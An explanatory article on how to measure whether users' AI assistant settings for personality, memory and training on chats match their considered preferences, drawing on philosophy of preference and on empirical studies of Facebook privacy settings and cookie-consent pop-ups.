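# Measuring whether users' AI settings match their considered preferences

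## AI assistant settings and how people end up with them

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their settings are lasting options that change how the assistant behaves or what the company does with the user's data. For example, settings can control the tone of replies, whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and whether the company may use those conversations to train later models. It is easy to check how an account is set, but much harder to find out whether a setting matches the user's considered preference, meaning what the user would want after understanding the options and thinking them over. Most of the tested methods for finding this out come from research on privacy settings, cookie consent and economics.

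A ChatGPT user might have her personality menu set to Friendly, with memory turned on and OpenAI allowed to train on her chats. These settings look alike on the settings page, but probably only the personality ever involved a decision. OpenAI describes the menu's starting value, Default, as clear and neutral, so somebody had to open the menu and pick Friendly, the "warm and chatty" option. The training switch starts on for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and memory was most likely on when she arrived. Even the choice of Friendly may have taken only a few seconds and little thought.

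### The settings in late 2026

ChatGPT's personality menu has six alternatives to Default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Changing the personality immediately affects all chats, including old ones, but not the assistant's abilities or safety rules. Users can also turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and some formatting habits up or down, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. They can also write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* defines as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. A saved memory that the user wants serious answers can override much of a preset's style, so a user who has ChatGPT set to Friendly may get rather sober replies.

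Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* describes a plan to remove Claude's styles menu and the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. Styles that users wrote will become "skills", which they call up with a typed command. Anyone who wants one tone everywhere can describe it in a text box for account-wide instructions, which Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* covers. Gemini has a similar feature, Instructions for Gemini, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

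*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in commercial assistants, reports that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. The companies' own pages mostly agree. Claude's memory starts on for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off for Team and Enterprise accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini's use of past chats was on by default at launch, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Microsoft tells Copilot users that they can disable personalization and memory at any time, which suggests that both start on. The default can also depend on location. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's saved memories were on in every market except the EU.

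"Memory on" means different things in different products. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics, but users can switch them on. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that some users may find such memories useful, such as a gluten allergy for meal planning. Google, by contrast, warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when Memory is on. Google also lists Memory among the features for which it relies on users' consent under EU and UK law. Yet Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says the setting is on by default, so legal consent is evidently a poor guide to whether a user made a decision.

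All six companies train on consumer chats by default, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that new Claude users would choose their training preference at sign-up and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. After 8 October 2025, existing users had to choose to keep using Claude. Although Claude asks users to choose, people opening a new account have to switch training off themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

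| Assistant | Training setting | Default | What else to know | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improve the model for everyone | On for personal accounts | Voice mode and the coding tool Codex have separate controls | OpenAI |
| Claude | Help improve our AI models | On unless the user switches it off | Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years with it on, 30 days with it off | Engadget, Tom's Guide |
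| Gemini | Keep Activity | On for adults | A separate setting for audio and live recordings starts off | Google |
| Copilot | Training on conversation activity | On | A separate setting for voice conversations starts off | Engadget |
| Grok | Data sharing, under "Grok & Third-Party Collaborators" | On | Also covers the user's public posts on X | Engadget |
| Meta AI | None for US users | Chats go to training | UK and EU users can object through a form | Engadget |

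Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls more than training. When it is off, new chats no longer appear in the user's history, and Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify among the services Gemini can no longer reach. Engadget's assurance that opting out of training shouldn't affect day-to-day use is therefore wrong for Gemini. A user who dislikes training may still leave Keep Activity on to keep Calendar access, so her setting reflects her view of the whole bundle and is weak evidence of her view of training. Meta AI offers US users no training setting, so researchers have nothing to compare even a firm preference with.

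### Never seen, clicked through, actively chosen

People can end up with identical settings in quite different ways, and some have never seen the setting at all. In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, Kantrowitz (2026) was surprised to learn that the leading AI companies train on conversations by default, after already typing financial and medical information into chatbots. Kantrowitz writes about technology companies for a living, so many people outside that line of work have presumably missed the setting too. Surveys give some idea of how many.

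Other users saw the option but clicked through just to get past it. Claude's 2025 pop-up made this likely, because after the deadline users had to answer it before they could continue. Everyone who kept using Claude therefore has a recorded answer, which looks the same whether they read the text and weighed five years of data retention against better models or were hurrying to finish an email.

A user has actively chosen a setting if they noticed the alternatives and picked one for a reason. Finding a setting switched on is better evidence of this if it is off by default, because someone had to turn it on. Claude's sensitive topics setting is an example. However, the first time Claude declines to save a sensitive memory, it shows a one-time notice from which the user can turn the setting on, so they may have done so with a single tap in the middle of another task.

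A log of setting changes doesn't reliably show which settings users chose. Someone may change a setting by clicking through a prompt without thinking about it. Someone else may deliberately keep a default. For example, she can open ChatGPT's data controls, read the description, decide that she is fine with helping to improve the model, and close the window. The log won't include her choice because she didn't change anything.

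Companies also change settings after users have set them. When Anthropic converts custom styles into skills, the new skills are off by default. If a user wrote a style carefully, it stops applying unless she turns the new skill on, and a researcher who looked only at her current settings would conclude that she never wanted one.

### Defaults, choice architecture, frames and deceptive design

A default is the value a setting has if the user does nothing. For example, ChatGPT's training switch is on until somebody turns it off. Defaults are part of the choice architecture, which is the layout, wording, order and preselection of the options. In Gemini, for example, Google put the training control on the Activity page, under a name that mentions keeping activity but not training. Every menu has some choice architecture, since its items have to appear in some order.

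A frame is a feature of the choice architecture that can change what people pick but not what they prefer to end up with. Wording is the clearest example. Suppose OpenAI showed half its users "Improve the model for everyone" and the other half "Let OpenAI train on my chats". The switch would do the same thing for both groups, but they would probably leave it on at different rates. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Kantrowitz that labels like the first appeal to the user's sense of social good and suggest that refusing will make the product worse.

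Gemini's loss of calendar access changes what the user ends up with, so it is not a frame in this sense, and a person who responds to it may be making a sensible trade. Defaults are harder to classify. A default acts as a frame when a user leaves a switch alone because changing it is too much bother. But if she takes the preselected value as the company's advice, she has learned something, or thinks she has, and her preference itself may have changed.

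A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface that steers users by misleading, obstructing or pressuring them. Two hypothetical examples are a memory switch that, when off, hides the list of memories while the assistant keeps using them, and an assistant that asks the user to allow training every time she starts a chat, until she agrees. Real cases are harder to judge. King thinks the "improve the model" language obscures what the companies are doing, but the label is accurate, if incomplete, and OpenAI's help page explains the switch plainly to anyone who looks it up. Audits of opt-out designs try to settle such disputes by examining the whole route a user has to take, not just the label.

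### Why a setting and a considered preference come apart

There are five main causes of a gap, and no single test catches them all.

The simplest reason for a mismatch between a setting and a user's preference is that the user does not know the setting exists. Researchers can detect this by direct comparison, in which they ask people what they want and whether they knew they could choose, then check the answers against their actual account settings. Not knowing about a setting does not always produce a mismatch, since many people who have never seen the memory switch may be glad that memory is on.

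Users who misunderstand a setting are harder to spot because they feel informed. Similar settings can work differently across products, so users may wrongly expect one assistant to work like another. Turning training off in ChatGPT leaves the chat history intact, while turning off Keep Activity in Gemini stops new chats from appearing in the history. A ChatGPT user may also assume that turning memory off stops training, but OpenAI treats them as separate settings. Or she may opt out of training and then press thumbs-up on a reply, which allows OpenAI to train on that entire conversation. Claude users who opt out might expect their old chats to be removed from existing models, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. An informed-choice experiment can test whether such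 misunderstandings matter by giving a random group of users an accurate explanation before they choose and comparing their choices with everyone else's. If the explanation doesn't change their choices, the misunderstanding was probably harmless.

Inertia also keeps people on settings they don't want. These users know about the setting, understand it and want the other value, but haven't got round to changing it. Engadget estimates that opting out takes about a minute per service, so effort alone can't explain much; more likely, people keep putting it off. Direct comparison can detect inertia if researchers look only at users who already knew about and understood the setting, and find that a gap remains between their settings and their preferences. Comparing groups who started from different defaults also helps, since inertia leaves each group near its own default.

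A user who keeps a preselected value may be putting off a change, or the preselection may have framed the choice in a way that swayed her judgement. Researchers can separate these explanations by making everyone answer, with nothing preselected, and varying only the wording. Nobody can then put off the decision, so any difference between the groups comes from the wording. Researchers can also look for consistent choosers, people who would pick the same option under every frame tested, and give more weight to their choices.

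The last cause is a passing taste. The Cynical personality teases the user and makes sarcastic remarks, which a user may find very funny at first and less so a few days later, when it is still there in every chat. Reversal rates (the share of users who undo a setting within a stated period) catch some of these cases, but a user can tire of a personality and never go back to the menu to change it. Questions about regret catch some of the cases that reversal rates miss. Delayed re-elicitation, which means asking people to choose again after some time without relying on their earlier answer, works even if users don't remember where the menu is.

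Some users have lasting tastes that they wish would fade. The woman with the Friendly assistant may enjoy its warmth as much after six months, yet think she would be better off wanting blunter advice. She would not change the setting, and if asked to choose again, she would still pick Friendly. Only an interview about second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have or act on) is likely to reveal this conflict.

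## What a considered preference is

A considered preference is how a user would rank options on reflection. For example, she might rank having ChatGPT's memory on above having it off. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines an ordinary preference in nearly the same way. On his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after thinking about everything she considers relevant to their value. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that such a ranking is subjective, because Jill applies her own standards, and total, because she applies all of them. "Off would be more private" is therefore a reason she might have, but not yet a preference. A considered preference also requires that Jill has her facts right. She need not have actually done the thinking, and most users never will for most settings.

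A user's considered preference is what she would choose if she read what a setting does and thought about it. It can differ from the choice she made, the wish she states on the spot, her satisfaction and her interest. For example, a Claude user might have hurried through the 2025 pop-up and left training on. If a survey asked her today, she might say she wants it off, because "training" sounds bad. She is satisfied with Claude and hasn't thought about the matter since. Her interest may lie in switching training off, since she has typed in details of an illness and gains almost nothing from Anthropic having them. Yet after reading and thinking about the setting, she might leave it on, because she wants later models to give other patients better answers. Her considered preference would then match her current setting, but only by luck.

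Satisfaction is a poor substitute for a considered preference because people can be satisfied with incompatible things. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines Mary, who starts out in a cheap health insurance plan with limited coverage, prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, she starts out in an expensive plan with generous coverage and feels the same way about that one. In a satisfaction survey, she would give the highest rating to whichever plan she started in.

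A person's interest is harder to separate from her considered preferences, because some philosophers define it by what she would want on reflection. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that even they usually exclude some informed desires, to allow for people who knowingly sacrifice themselves for others. Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed ones, though satisfying them is often a good sign of it. Research on settings doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because a study can find out what users would want without showing that they would be better off with it.

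### What counts as reflection

The main accounts come from moral philosophy and from the economics of public policy, so every application to AI settings here is an extension.

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person confronts the desire with the relevant available facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a time when they could make a difference. Brandt wanted the reflection to be value-free, so nobody may praise, shame or reward the person during it. Any desires that remain count as rational, however peculiar they are. A user considering Claude's training setting would have to do more than read once that Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years. She would have to picture particular chats, perhaps the ones about her divorce, still in storage in the fourth year, as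 well as the better models that such chats help to produce. If she still wanted training on, her desire would count as rational.

In Peter Railton's version, an actual person, A, has an imaginary counterpart, A+, who is the same person with complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's actual position. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), which quotes the passage from Railton, presents this indirect wording as a way of avoiding the conditional fallacy, which is roughly the mistake of assuming that whatever suits the idealised person also suits the actual one. For example, A+ forgets nothing, so she has little use for an assistant that remembers her gluten allergy. But she knows that A forgets to mention the allergy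 when asking for recipes, and may well want A to have memory on.

Sobel traces these full-information accounts to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one a person prefers when fully acquainted with both. Later versions differ over how much the person must know. Bernard Williams required only that she have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that she imagine the options accurately. The accounts remain controversial. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's account can hardly achieve all its goals.

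In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended changes to choice architecture that steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. Their test was whether a change makes choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". This test is often easy to apply. Edna, another of Sunstein's invented characters, thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. She is glad when the university enrols everyone automatically. Someone who had been meaning for months to turn off training would presumably also welcome a change of default.

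The test is less clear when the nudge changes the person's mind. Suppose a user would have refused an AI's memory feature in March, got it by default, and by June can't imagine doing without it. She is worse off by her March judgement but better off by her June one. Sunstein acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests that such cases may call for studying people's welfare directly. On Brandt's account, the judgement that counts is the one she would still hold if she knew the facts, regardless of when she made it. Getting used to the feature may or may not have taught her any of those facts.

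### The argument for testing settings

The case for measuring settings against considered preferences rests on three premises:

1. There is a fact about what the user would want on reflection.
2. Researchers can state the conditions of reflection without building in the answer.
3. A study that they could actually run comes close to those conditions.

If all these premises are true, a user's choice in such a study is good evidence of her considered preference, and a setting that differs from that choice is a mismatch. Critics have disputed each premise, usually when discussing whole lives, medical decisions or shopping.

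### Preferences made up on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are the best-known proponents of the view that people often construct their preferences when asked, instead of recalling ones they already have. If so, a user may have no preference until a researcher asks about it, and how the researcher asks may determine the answer.

Infante and colleagues describe a standard demonstration, an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and then said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Losing a mug evidently matters more to people than gaining one, which explains the gap but doesn't show whether $7.12 is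 too high or $3.12 too low. Users likewise stand to lose an AI's memory feature if it starts on and to gain it if it starts off, though the gap could be smaller or absent in software.

Waiting to see whether people are happy with the result does not solve the problem, because their later approval can depend on the framing just as much as their original choice did. Sunstein gives the example of Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas agrees because his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but he would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by agreeing. Sunstein thinks Thomas would be content either way. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that this contentment may not last. If Thomas reads a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation, he may wish he had refused.

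Survey questions can have the same effect. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, asking whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden noted that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge.

The best reply is that a considered preference is what the user would conclude after careful thought, so it doesn't have to exist in advance. Similarly, someone who has never multiplied 17 by 23 has no stored answer, but will get 391 by working it out carefully. The comparison fails for people like Thomas, who reach different conclusions depending on how they think a question through, so there may be no single considered preference to find.

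Researchers can check how many users have consistent preferences by asking the same question in several ways and at several times, much as economists look for people who choose consistently. Some users probably do have considered preferences about some settings. This seems more likely for whether a company may train on their medical questions than for whether they prefer the Candid setting to Efficient, though that is a guess.

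Sunstein suggests that when people have no preference, we look at what informed, active choosers typically select. This could help a company pick a default, but it is much less informative about any particular user, who may differ from the people who chose actively.

### Stating the conditions without the answer

Some philosophers think a person's desires determine what is good for them, but only once those desires have been corrected. David Enoch doubts that these philosophers have a reason to require the correction. Sobel summarises the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading made it three o'clock, no reading could be wrong and the batteries wouldn't matter. Enoch suspects that these philosophers correct desires only because actual desires lead to answers the philosophers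 already consider wrong.

Research on settings carries a similar risk. A researcher convinced that no sensible person would allow training could keep adding alarming facts until most participants refused, then report that people refuse on reflection.

Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has her clear her palate between samples, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. We can see why these steps help without knowing her favourite in advance, because they give her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false idea of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

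For settings, though, Sobel's reason seems good enough. A user who turns memory off to stop her chats being used for training wants something that the memory switch doesn't do. Researchers can correct her belief without judging whether she ought to want it. By the same reasoning, they should include the facts about what the setting does, whichever choice they favor. The explanation should mention both the five-year storage and the use of chats to improve models. Researchers can also finalize the text before they see anyone's choices.

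A more serious difficulty is that some options may be impossible to compare from one point of view. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have an accurate idea of all her possible first kisses, because after the first few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. A year later, Connie Rosati made a broader version of the objection, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. A normal person has to be one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and another sort to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that the actual person would have to care what such an adviser wanted, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who is obsessed with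 chocolate wants her to.

Norlin replies that these arguments only work against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati herself refers to ordinary optimal conditions, in which the person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Those conditions are enough for judging most settings. A user can compare Friendly with Efficient by spending a week with each, and she will be much the same person at the end. The adviser in a study is also less alien than A+, since she is the user an hour or a few weeks later.

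Memory may be an exception, because after two years with an assistant that knows her history, a user can't judge the alternative as the person she was at the start. Long use of a very warm assistant might also change what she looks for in other people, and each version of her could then prefer the life she has. The training setting feels the same on or off, so trying both would teach her nothing, and she has to rely on a description of what the company does.

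### No error-free chooser underneath

After defining fair conditions for a choice, a study still has to approximate them. The usual approach is to remove misinformation, distraction and pressure, then treat whatever the user picks as her own view. Infante and colleagues criticise a similar procedure in economics, which Hausman calls preference purification. They think it assumes that every person contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell distorts how those preferences are expressed. They know of no psychological theory that supports the existence of such an agent.

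Their main example is a cafeteria customer named Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may be unable to work out by reasoning how to weigh one against the other. Since he has Joe's feelings, he still leans towards whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

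The example is convincing for choices like the one between cake and fruit, but Infante and colleagues accept that other choices can be plainly mistaken. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest one, and it is reasonable to call that an error. The user who turns memory off to stop training has made the same kind of error. Researchers can identify it by comparing her aim with what the switch does, without assuming an inner agent.

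Hausman has made a similar reply for preferences in general. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, her own attitudes show what she would prefer if they fitted together. His critics answered that the example still assumes an inner agent. But the example seems to require only a conflict among attitudes she already has and a fairly obvious way to resolve it. If her attitudes could fit together equally well in two ways, Hausman's approach doesn't determine which she would prefer.

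When users choose an assistant's personality, there is often no fact that settles how to trade one trait against another. A user may like both warmth and short answers, for example, without there being a right answer about how much of one is worth how much of the other. A well-run study can therefore come close to the conditions of reflection and still find no answer for some users. Participants need to be able to say that they have no preference, and researchers should not assume that every choice reveals a preference the participant already had.

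### Four working criteria

Researchers can check whether a user's answer is informed, stable over time, unaffected by how the question is framed, and endorsed by her. An answer that meets all four conditions is good evidence of a considered preference, but researchers can't observe what she would want after ideal reflection, and more thought might still change her answer.

An informed user knows that the setting exists and what each value does, including side effects such as the loss of calendar access in Gemini. She also has no false belief whose correction would change her answer. This standard is closer to Williams's than to Railton's, because researchers cannot interview A+, Railton's fully informed and rational version of a person.

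A user's answer is stable if she gives it again some weeks later without relying on what she said before. Passing states can affect even choices about the future. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever the delivery time. A user who changes her assistant's personality just after an irritating reply may also be acting on a passing state. A stable preference can still change for a reason, for example if she receives a diagnosis and no longer wants health topics in memory.

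A preference is independent of the frame if the user's answer stays the same when researchers change the wording, the order or the preselected value but not the outcome. Her answer may still change when the outcome does, as with Gemini's Keep Activity setting.

The last criterion is that the user endorses her answer, meaning that when researchers show it to her with its consequences, she accepts it as the one she wants to act on. This partly addresses Rosati's worry about advice from a self the user doesn't recognise. It also excludes answers that reflect tastes she would rather not have, a conflict the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in terms of first-order and second-order desires. Endorsement alone is not enough, since people readily endorse choices that rest on a false belief.

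### Indifferent users and conflicting answers

Some users will understand a setting and not care which value it has. They have no mismatch, whatever their setting is, but a study that forces them to choose will count some of them as mismatched. Suppose 40 percent of users don't care about a setting with two values, and everyone else already has the value they want. If the indifferent users pick at random, half of them will pick the value they don't have, and the study will report a mismatch rate of 20 percent when the true rate is zero.

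Not caring is also different from being unable to decide, as SuperReasoner was. A small bonus can help distinguish the two. Slightly faster replies with Efficient should settle the choice for a user who is indifferent between Friendly and Efficient, but probably won't for one who is torn between warmth and brevity. The setting may still affect either user's interests. For example, someone who doesn't care whether her chats are used for training may still suffer if they leak.

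The other hard case is a user whose answers meet some of the criteria and fail others. Say she reads an accurate explanation and turns training off, then a month later chooses to have it on. Neither answer depends on how the question is worded, and each time she says the choice is what she really wants. Researchers should find out what she remembers before deciding which answer to count, rather than averaging the two or automatically taking the later one. If she has forgotten about the five-year storage, her second answer was not informed and the first is better evidence. If she remembers it but now minds it less, she has changed her view, and the second answer should count.

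More information won't always settle whether a setting matches a considered preference. The woman who enjoys her Friendly assistant but wishes she wanted blunter advice may meet every criterion except endorsement. Researchers would ignore that wish if they counted her setting as a match, and override the choice she would make every time if they counted it as a mismatch. They should record her case separately and report both what she would choose and what she wishes she would choose.

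## Comparing settings with what users say they want

Direct comparison is the simplest way to test a setting. For an assistant's memory switch, it takes four steps:

1. Record the actual setting. The company can look it up. An outside researcher can ask the user to install a browser extension that reads it, or to send a screenshot after she has answered the questions.
2. Ask what she believes the setting is, and let her say that she doesn't know.
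3. Explain briefly what on and off do, and ask which she wants. She can also answer that she has no preference.
4. Compare the actual setting with her belief and her wish.

The mismatch rate is the share of users whose actual setting differs from the one they say they want. Some of these users have a mistaken belief that the setting is already what they want, like someone who closes a cookie banner thinking that this refuses cookies. Others have a known mismatch, meaning they know the setting is not what they want but haven't changed it. A reminder of the current setting might be all that users with a mistaken belief need, but users with a known mismatch already know their setting.

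The counts below are invented, for 200 users of an assistant with a memory switch.

| | Knows the setting | Is wrong about it | Doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the current value | 104 | 8 | 18 | 130 |
| Wants the other value | 18 | 22 | 10 | 50 |
| Has no preference | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 32 | 38 | 200 |

The mismatch rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. Mistaken beliefs account for 11 percentage points, known mismatches for 9, and users who don't know their setting for the other 5.

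If the researchers had asked users what they thought their setting was, but not what they wanted it to be, they would have found 70 users (35 percent) who were wrong or didn't know. Only 32 of those 70 want the other value, and the researchers would have missed all 18 users who know their setting and want the other value. Most of the published studies leave out the user's belief, the user's wish or the actual setting, so their headline figures measure different things.

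### Facebook users' settings and wishes

The best evidence comes from Facebook, and it may not carry over to AI assistants. For *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (2011), Liu, Gummadi and colleagues paid 200 American users a dollar each to install an app that read the privacy settings of everything they had uploaded. The app then showed users up to ten of their own photos and asked who they ideally wanted to see each one, with options from only themselves to everyone on Facebook. Of 907 photos picked at random, 37 percent had the audience the user wanted. Of the 575 that didn't, 443 were open to more people than the user wanted.

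Facebook's default at the time was to show content to everyone. Liu and colleagues concluded that poor defaults were only part of the problem, because photos whose settings users had changed matched their wishes 39 percent of the time, hardly more often than a random sample of photos. But the random sample also included many photos with changed settings, which makes the comparison less informative. Within that sample, the setting was right for 118 of the 414 photos open to everyone (29 percent) and 214 of the 493 photos with a narrower audience (43 percent). Photos at the default matched less often, but the others were still wrong more than half the time.

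Some of these mismatches were hard to avoid. Facebook applied one audience to a whole album, so a user who wanted to hide a single beach photo from her colleagues had to hide the album or move the photo. Other settings may have been right when the user chose them, since people's wishes about old posts can change. Liu and colleagues didn't ask users what they believed their settings were, so their figures don't show which mismatches users knew about.

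Netter, Riesner and colleagues, in *Privacy Settings in Online Social Networks*, compared Facebook users' actual settings with both their beliefs and their wishes. Between December 2011 and April 2012, 68 users, nearly all with an academic background, took part in person at the University of Regensburg. For posts and pictures from their own profiles, they marked which of 15 people (12 contacts and 3 strangers) they thought could see each item and which they wanted to see it. Across 8,505 such decisions, their beliefs were correct 82.1 percent of the time, and actual visibility matched what they wanted 75.4 percent of the time.

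Netter and colleagues don't report how often a wrong belief and an unwanted setting occurred together, but their totals show the minimum share of mismatches that participants knew about. The visibility was unwanted in 24.6 percent of cases, and participants were wrong about it in 17.9 percent. Even if every wrong belief concerned an unwanted setting, participants would have known about the mismatch in the other 6.7 percent of cases, which is about a quarter of all mismatches. The actual share is at least that large.

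Netter and colleagues, in Regensburg, found a match rate twice that of Liu and colleagues, partly because the two teams counted differently. If a photo is open to friends of friends but its owner wants only friends to see it, Liu and colleagues would record one failure, while Netter and colleagues would record a success for every friend on the list. The number of options also affects the rate. A memory switch has only two values, so its mismatch rate will tend to be lower than that of a menu with five audiences, even if users understand both equally well.

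*A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, 2012) let participants check apparent mismatches between their settings and what they said they wanted, a step that studies of AI settings could copy. At Columbia University, 65 students said which of 12 kinds of information, such as posts about alcohol or religion, they wanted to show to or hide from friends, friends of friends, members of their university network and strangers. A program then searched their profiles for keywords, tested what each group could see, and showed each student every apparent error. All 65 confirmed at least one error, for a total of 1,191, although 95 percent had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. About a third of the errors were posts hidden from people the student wanted to reach. The program looked only for certain topics,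 so the study gives no overall mismatch rate.

*Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to read 18 settings, including several about advertising, from the accounts of 195 American users. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, and the average was 5.74, with "I don't know" counted as wrong. The fact that everyone made an error is less striking than it sounds, because if people had an independent one-in-five chance of error on each of the 18 settings, 98 percent would make at least one.

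Lowens and colleagues showed participants each actual setting and asked them to rate their concern about it on a five-point scale, but didn't ask which value they wanted. The average rating was 2.35, and it was nearly the same for settings participants had got wrong (2.37) as for those they had got right (2.34). Many people were apparently wrong about settings that they didn't much mind. Lowens and colleagues warn against this reading, because most participants wanted more control over their data but felt resigned about getting it, and their trust in Facebook fell during the study. Resignation might well explain the low ratings, but it is less clear why a resigned user would be no more concerned about an unwelcome surprise than about a setting she already knew. Asking participants which value they wanted would have helped to settle this.

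### Wishes about defaults and consent records

*Navigating Social Media Privacy* (Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 541 people about settings on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, TikTok or Snapchat. Each participant saw screenshots of one platform's settings, learned the defaults, and said whether they were satisfied with each default or wanted it to be more or less private. Ninety-two percent wanted at least one setting to be more private than its default.

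The survey doesn't give a mismatch rate, because the researchers didn't look at anyone's account. A user who turned off personalised ads years ago might still say that the default should be more private. The survey is more informative about settings that users had never seen, since those are presumably still at their defaults. On LinkedIn, 67 percent of participants had never seen the personalised ads setting and 70 percent wanted it to be more private, so at least 37 percent were in both groups.

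The share of participants who wanted more privacy varied by platform and setting. On Facebook, where anyone can see profile details by default, 81 percent wanted them to be more private, but on LinkedIn, where people hope employers will find them, only 37 percent did. Both platforms show posts only to friends by default, and fewer than one in five of their participants wanted a smaller audience. People seem to have considered what each setting was for. The setting for personalised ads is probably the closest match to the one for AI training, because both concern what the company does with a user's data. On every platform, between 62 and 80 percent of participants wanted more privacy for personalised ads.

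Another approach is to show people a record of their own choices. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added cookie consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. After each person had seen 32 pop-ups, the researchers showed them a chart of their answers and asked how well it matched their ideal.

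Nouwens and colleagues report that 25 participants said their answers did not match their ideal. But 11 of those 25 somewhat agreed that the answers matched, and 3 neither agreed nor disagreed, so only 11 disagreed. The published responses also add up to 30 people, not 40. When asked to explain the difference, participants most often blamed the design of the pop-ups, which they said came too often and got in the way. Some felt forced to accept, although they could refuse on the second page. Others had feared that a website would stop working, or didn't know what their ideal was.

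The experiment itself is better evidence of a mismatch. The same people saw some pop-ups with a "reject all" button on the first page and some without it, and they accepted 22 to 23 percentage points more often when it was missing. When the first page also listed the purposes of the tracking, the companies involved or both, they accepted 8 to 20 points less often. If participants wanted to accept equally often with and without the reject button, the mismatch rates in the two cases must add up to at least 22 points, no matter how often they wanted to accept.

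### What is known about AI assistants

No known study compares AI assistant users' actual settings with the ones they want. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), in which ten people did tasks with a chatbot. The controls for model training and memory were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for or used them. When a privacy panel displayed the same controls, eight people explored them and five used at least one.

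Those five probably wanted something the existing settings didn't provide, or came to want it when they saw the panel. But seeing a panel about privacy may itself make people feel they should protect something, and ten people are too few to estimate a mismatch rate.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports that many users worry about training being on by default. One complained that the label on ChatGPT's switch used to mention chat history and model training but now mentions only improving the model for everyone, and that none of the guides reflected the change. Some users evidently have settings they don't want, but people who complain are unlikely to be typical, so their complaints don't show how common the problem is.

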